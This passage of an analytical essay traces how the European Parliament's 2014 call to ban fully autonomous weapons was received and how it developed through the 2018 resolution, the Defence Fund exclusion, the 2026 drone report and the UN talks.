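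Most of Schmitt's objections do not apply to paragraph 2(d). They concern where a state may use force, against whom, and what it must do afterwards, while the paragraph concerns whether a human takes part in the strike. The sentences he attacked can also be wrong about the law because they describe existing law, whereas paragraph 2(d) asks governments to do something new. A critic could call that request unwise or unworkable, but not a misstatement of existing law. His complaint about imprecision does apply, because the paragraph calls for a ban on a category of weapon without defining it.

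Schmitt chose to focus this post on drones, but his silence on autonomous weapons does not imply that he agreed with the call to ban them. In 2013 he had published a reply to *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report, arguing that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves.

Anthony Dworkin of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave a more favourable assessment the day after the vote, in Just Security's *The Political Support and Divisions Behind the European Parliament Resolution on Drones*. He picked out largely the same passages as Schmitt, who wrote a week later. He too found some of the language unclear, and he expected many EU governments to accept a right of self-defence where a host state was unable or unwilling to act. Unlike Schmitt, he treated these passages mainly as political obstacles. Governments disagreed about them, and he worried that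 some would see the resolution as a sign of the disputes that a common policy would bring.

Dworkin nonetheless welcomed Parliament's call for a common position. Without one, he argued, the EU would have no credible response if a country such as China killed a proclaimed enemy abroad with a drone. He doubted that governments would agree on one soon, because every member state had to consent, and Britain and France in particular were wary of appearing to accuse the United States of breaking the law. Several governments also feared questions about intelligence they had shared. He thought only the demand for more openness from countries that use armed drones would be acceptable to nearly all of them.

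Dworkin did not discuss autonomous weapons, and only part of his pessimism applies to them. A common European position would still have required unanimity, and Britain opposed a ban. But embarrassment over American strikes was not an obstacle, because no ally was using fully autonomous weapons to kill suspected terrorists and Europeans could oppose them without accusing an ally. In that respect, paragraph 2(d) was an easier request than the rest of the resolution.

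Tyler Cullis was more hopeful about the resolution's effect on Washington. *Europe Shows Resistance to US Drone Policies* (Cullis, 2014), published on the foreign policy site LobeLog, argued that the White House's legal case was already weak and could become "untenable" if Europe seriously committed itself to rejecting it in public. This partly answers Schmitt, though Cullis too wrote before him, because a parliament can put pressure on a government without drafting like a court. It does not excuse the mistakes Schmitt found, and again it does not concern autonomy. Cullis also observed that few people in the United States had noticed the vote.

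### How campaigners and the press received the clause

Most of the early publicity was about drone strikes. The headline of Reprieve's press release, *MEPs Vote in Landslide for Ban on Covert Drone Strikes* (2014), mentioned only those. In Pakistan, where many of the strikes had taken place, The Nation's *‘Illegal’ drone hits condemned in landslide EU vote* opened with a proposed ban on American strikes. A few days later, The Express Tribune's *Drones and the EU’s conscience* (2014) quoted Reprieve's legal director, Kat Craig, who interpreted the vote as a call for European governments to disclose their part in the CIA programme.

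Legal publications gave the clause more attention, at least in their first reports. The headline of Just Security's post, *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Drones, Targeted Killings, and Fully Autonomous Weapons*, gave autonomous weapons the same prominence as the other two subjects. The post quoted paragraph 2(d) in full but left out 2(c), on arms control for drones. A note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) also listed the ban among Parliament's demands, but it gave the date of the joint motion, 25 February, as the date of the vote.

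The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament resolution a first* made the clause calling for a ban its main news. It stressed that 90% of the members who voted were in favour, which is correct for the resolution as a whole but is weak evidence of support for the clause. The campaign expected the call for a ban to influence policy in EU countries. By its count, at least 44 states had given their views on autonomous weapons since May 2013, including 13 of the EU's 28 members, so more than half of EU governments had not yet done so.

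The campaign also quoted Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green who had signed the joint motion. She said that killer robots did not exist yet but that their development was "in full swing", and she was concerned about the lack of accountability for weapons that chose their own targets. The resolution does not give this reason for the ban. Her concern and Gahler's could lead to different rules. A government might meet hers by making commanders legally liable for whatever the machine did, but his would still require a person to judge the use of force.

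In the text of its announcement, Stop Killer Robots wrote that the resolution was "believed to be the first" in which Parliament had asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the headline stated this as fact. PAX, a founding member of the campaign, published a version of the same announcement under the headline *European Parliament Resolution on Killer Robots a First*, which also omitted the qualification and described a resolution on armed drones as one on killer robots. The campaign did not say how it had checked the claim or which earlier resolutions it had looked at.

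The claim is plausible. Campaigners began to press for a ban only in November 2012, so any earlier resolution would probably date from the fifteen months or so before the 2014 one. Parliament did adopt resolutions on defence in that period, and two of the members who drafted them spoke in the February debate. Gahler, who had written the 2013 report on Europe's defence industry, said it had called for modern military capabilities, explicitly including drones. Koppa, who had written that year's report on the common security and defence policy, called autonomous weapons unacceptable. She did not suggest that Parliament had already said so, though she would have had every reason to mention it. No other speaker referred to an earlier call for a ban, and the 2014 resolution does not cite one.

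All of this evidence rests on a lack of mentions. The campaign and the members could both have missed a sentence deep in a long defence resolution, just as much of the press missed paragraph 2(d). Until somebody searches the 2013 texts for such a sentence, the campaign's "believed to be" is more accurate than its headline.

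## What Parliament and SEDE did after 2014

None of the three addressees adopted the ban that paragraph 2(d) called for. The European Parliament's list of events for the 2014 procedure ends with the vote. The Commission may still have sent a written reply, which it files separately, but it had little reason to discuss autonomous weapons there because paragraph 2(d) was not addressed to it.

The Council also did not adopt the common position on armed drones that Parliament had requested in paragraph 3. In July 2018 the EU still had none, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2018 European Parliament resolution P8_TA-PROV(2018)0312*. PAX, which kept asking for one, wrote that Parliament had "frequently tried to address" armed drones while the governments stayed silent. In January 2026 Parliament was still calling for common rules of engagement for armed drones and did not mention an existing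 common position.

### The 2017 study on a common position

The Subcommittee on Human Rights (DROI) tried to help by commissioning a draft of the Council's text, *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones*, from Jessica Dorsey, an associate fellow at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague. PAX's *EU seeks unity on armed drones* shows that Dorsey also worked for PAX, which was campaigning for such a position.

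Dorsey wrote a model Council decision and presented it at a DROI workshop on 22 March 2017. Experts from the Red Cross and the EU's diplomatic service discussed it with members of Parliament. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones* reports that they disagreed about whether armed drones needed new international law. Some members wanted common European principles, while others thought Europe already had a common basis. Parliament published the study and a record of the workshop that June.

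In its abstract in the University of Amsterdam's catalogue, *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones* (2017) starts from the 2014 resolution and notes that Parliament had since repeated its request for a common position several times. That request, in paragraph 3, concerned aircraft with a human pilot on the ground. A Council decision on armed drones would have left the ban on fully autonomous weapons, which paragraph 2(d) called for, to a separate negotiation.

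The call for a ban did reappear in Parliament's other work. In its July 2018 recommendation on the UN General Assembly, Parliament asked governments to negotiate a prohibition on deploying armed drones and armed robots without human intervention, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation. The recommendation uses the same test as paragraph 2(d), the absence of human intervention, but covers only deployment. A resolution on arms exports later that year (European Parliament, 2018) also cites the 2014 text. In September, between these two texts, Parliament adopted a resolution solely on autonomous weapons.

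### The 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons

The Greens initiated the resolution. In a press release on the day of the debate, Greens/EFA said it had pressed the other groups for months to agree to a debate and a resolution. Parliament used the same procedure as in 2014, so SEDE, the defence subcommittee, wrote no report, and any contribution it made came through individual members.

Several of those members had worked on the 2014 text. Barbara Lochbihler, who had spoken for the Greens in the earlier debate, signed the group's new draft, whose Dutch version is the European Parliament's *Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen* (2018). Michael Gahler, José Ignacio Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra and Tunne Kelam signed the EPP's draft, and all three had also signed the 2014 joint motion, which called for a ban.

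The EPP members' new draft, the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), contained no ban. They warned that Europe could lose its technological edge through "too many self-imposed restrictions" if other powers did not accept similar rules. They would have called a lethal weapon autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to change its own logic, disregard its original task and modify its rules of engagement without a human. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the definition would have excluded a drone that hunted down every vehicle of a certain type as instructed, with nobody approving the targets.

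The EPP also set a low standard for human control. Control would count as meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or break off an attack. Melzer had called this a human "on the loop" and doubted that such a person would have time to intervene. The EPP's position had changed considerably from four years earlier, in 2014, when it wanted to make it illegal for drones to make lethal decisions autonomously.

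The EPP nevertheless joined five other groups in tabling the final text, which did call for a ban. Parliament adopted it on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The share in favour fell from 90% in 2014 to 82%, but the 2018 vote is much better evidence of members' views on autonomous weapons because the resolution dealt only with that subject.

The adopted resolution defines lethal autonomous weapon systems as those "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets", according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It differs from the 2014 clause on nearly every point:

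| | Paragraph 2(d), 2014 | Resolution of September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Fully autonomous weapons", undefined | Lethal autonomous weapon systems, with a definition |
| Human role | "Human intervention" in strikes | Meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets |
| Defence against missiles | No exception | Exempt |
| Treaty | Not mentioned | Negotiations on a binding prohibition |
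| Common position | None on autonomy (paragraph 3 covers armed drones) | Requested before November 2018 |
| Addressees | High Representative, member states, Council | High Representative and the governments |
| EU money | Not mentioned (paragraph 5 asks for information on drone research) | No defence funds for such weapons |

The definition settles one of the problems that the 2014 wording had left open. It excludes systems built to defend forces or populations against fast-moving threats such as missiles, so a gun that protects a ship from missiles is exempt. If the target is an aircraft with people on board, a human operator should decide whether to fire. The EPP gave way on the ban but got this exemption, which matches its draft almost word for word.

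Other weapons are still hard to classify. The Harpy probably falls under the definition, since nobody chooses the individual radar it attacks. A government that wanted to keep it could argue that choosing the area, the time and the type of target gives its operators meaningful control. Parliament also counted "missiles capable of selective targeting" among the autonomous weapons under development, yet insisted that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons. Britain, then still a member, had the Brimstone missile, which can search an area for armoured vehicles by itself. Parliament's two statements are consistent only if launching such a missile into a chosen area is enough human control.

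Parliament also became more specific about what governments should do. It urged them to work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Heed the European Parliament's Call*). It also wanted a common position "as a matter of urgency", in time for that November's meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*).

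The adopted resolution cites the 2014 resolution in a list of texts in which Parliament had called for an international ban on these weapons. This overstates paragraph 2(d), which does not mention anything international. The EPP's draft cites the same resolution but describes the list only as Parliament's "various positions, recommendations and resolutions". Both the EPP and the Greens cited Melzer's study. Outside Parliament, PAX mentioned the two calls for a ban together in its report on the vote.

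Members kept the demand from 2014 but replaced almost all of its wording with vocabulary from elsewhere. The British campaign group Article 36 had introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the Red Cross had popularised the idea of "critical functions" in the Geneva talks.

### What the High Representative answered

Federica Mogherini, Catherine Ashton's successor as High Representative, addressed autonomous weapons directly in the 2018 debate. The minister who spoke for Ashton in 2014 had not mentioned them. Mogherini told members that humans must make the decisions on lethal force and remain accountable for them, according to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). She also said that international law applied to all weapons, that the Convention was the right forum and that new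 rules should not hamper civilian research. She promised to raise the subject with EU defence ministers.

This was more than the EU could say in 2013, when its delegate in Geneva took no side on a ban. But Mogherini's position still did not include a ban, and it did not result from Parliament's vote. The EU had spoken in Geneva on behalf of all its members two weeks earlier, as EEAS's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) records, and at two meetings before that.

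Governments could agree that humans should stay in control because that wording did not commit them to a position on a ban. Austria backed a ban in 2018. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration instead, and the United Kingdom still opposed new law. The Council needed unanimity, so it did not adopt the common position Parliament wanted by the November deadline. Parliament had more success with the EU budget, over which it has real power.

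### The Defence Fund exclusion

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development by European companies. The regulation that set it up needed Parliament's approval, so members could attach conditions. In March 2018 they had already opposed funding autonomous weapons through the smaller programme that preceded the Fund, and in the September resolution they announced that they would take a similar position on the Fund itself.

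Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in February 2019. In *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, the Greens/EFA group claimed to have secured only one initiative, a bar on funding "killer robots", and was unhappy with nearly everything else. The final regulation, 2021/697, followed in April 2021.

Under Article 10(6), the Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack the "possibility" of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The article makes an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Unlike the two resolutions, it is legally binding.

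The exclusion is still narrower than paragraph 2(d). It does not stop a member state from developing, buying or using an autonomous weapon with its own money. It covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that attacks radars or empty vehicles may qualify for support, even though people nearby would be at risk. And because the article refers to development, a company could argue, as it could under the 2014 clause, that early research falls outside it. Before the 2018 vote, the Greens/EFA group asked for an exclusion that also covered research, in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018).

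The word "possibility" makes the largest difference. Paragraph 2(d) would arguably cover a drone with an autonomous mode that its crew never switched on. But under Article 10(6), the Fund can pay for the same drone if it also has a mode in which a person chooses each target, because human control is then possible. A stricter reading would require that control in every mode, but the text contains no such requirement.

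Paragraph 2(d) of the 2014 resolution did not mention money, and Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019) links the exclusion to the resolution of 12 September 2018, not to the 2014 one. The exclusion does resemble the Greens' own 2014 draft, which made demands on research and on the Commission that the joint motion dropped, and the group secured some of them through the budget five years later.

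Governments have since adopted the idea themselves. In 2026 the Commission proposed AGILE, a €115 million programme to help small companies get new military technology to armed forces within one to three years. On 3 June the Council added an exclusion for certain lethal autonomous systems to its negotiating mandate, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement in July, and Eunews reported that the programme should start in early 2027.

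### SEDE's drone report of 2026

The European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026) records that SEDE handled AGILE for Parliament together with the industry committee. SEDE could not have done this in 2014, when it was a subcommittee of the Committee on Foreign Affairs. In December 2024, Parliament decided to make it a full committee, which can draft legislation and table reports in its own name.

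One of the committee's first large reports was on drone warfare. The rapporteur was Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the ECR, the group that had opposed the 2014 resolution. After the committee vote, he said that Europe must be ready "for the battlefield of today, not the last war", according to the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*. Parliament adopted the report as a resolution on 22 January 2026 by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions.

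The European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) runs to 327 paragraphs, most of them about producing, buying and shooting down drones. Members had worried in 2014 about what an ally was doing with armed drones, but Russia's war against Ukraine, where drones had inflicted more casualties than any other weapon, made them worry that Europe had too few.

Only paragraph 180 deals directly with who decides to kill. In it, Parliament calls on member states to ensure that international law strictly governs new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities, and asks for "a human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force". If "human-in-the-loop" has the meaning Melzer gave it, a person must order each attack. This is stricter than the test in the Defence Fund regulation, and arguably stricter than the one Parliament set in 2018.

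But Parliament does not ask for a ban or a treaty in this resolution. The resolution cites Parliament's 2025 resolutions on European defence and on Russian violations of EU airspace, but not its 2014 or 2018 resolutions. It mentions the UN disarmament office's recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons only in its list of references. Paragraph 179 warns that fully autonomous drones could bring swarms, deep strikes and "targeted assassinations", and treats them as a threat for which military and civil planners must prepare.

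Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament wants more autonomy. It encourages governments to build "swarm autonomy" into Europe's defence industry (paragraph 81), asks the Defence Fund to pay for research groups working on "AI autonomy" (paragraph 120), and wants ranges where operators can train in "autonomous targeting" (paragraph 248). It also recalls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, and the technology that enabled the drones "to autonomously identify and engage military targets" (paragraph 177).

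A drone that identifies and engages a target by itself is very close to what Parliament wanted to ban in 2014. Paragraph 177 is only just compatible with paragraph 180. Parliament recalls the Ukrainian technology without expressly recommending it, and the research it supports is for autonomous "operation and navigation", which need not include the decision to fire. Training in autonomous targeting is harder to reconcile with the human-in-the-loop principle. It would comply if the software proposed targets and a person approved each one, but the resolution does not say this.

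This resolution does not repeat the call for a ban, though it was the obvious place to do so and SEDE was the obvious committee to propose it. It keeps only the condition from paragraph 2(d) that a human must control lethal force. Parliament has not withdrawn its earlier calls, and leaving the demand out of one resolution does not repeal it.

The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) formally answers the resolution by paragraph number. It goes from paragraph 147, on funding, to paragraph 188, on public information, skipping everything Parliament said about artificial intelligence. Paragraph 180 was addressed to the member states, which partly explains the omission, but paragraph 177 was addressed to the Commission.

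### The UN talks

The expert talks that began in Geneva in May 2014 have not produced a treaty. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2022 a group of states including France and Germany proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or that operate wholly outside human control, and regulating the rest. The proposal brought two of the EU's largest military powers closer to Parliament's position, though it would prohibit fewer weapons than Parliament's 2018 definition covers.

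In 2023 the parties to the Convention told the expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument by the review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The UN General Assembly opened a second track in December 2023 by passing its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and states held consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly decides by majority, so a single government cannot block the start of treaty negotiations there, whereas one can in Geneva. But any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
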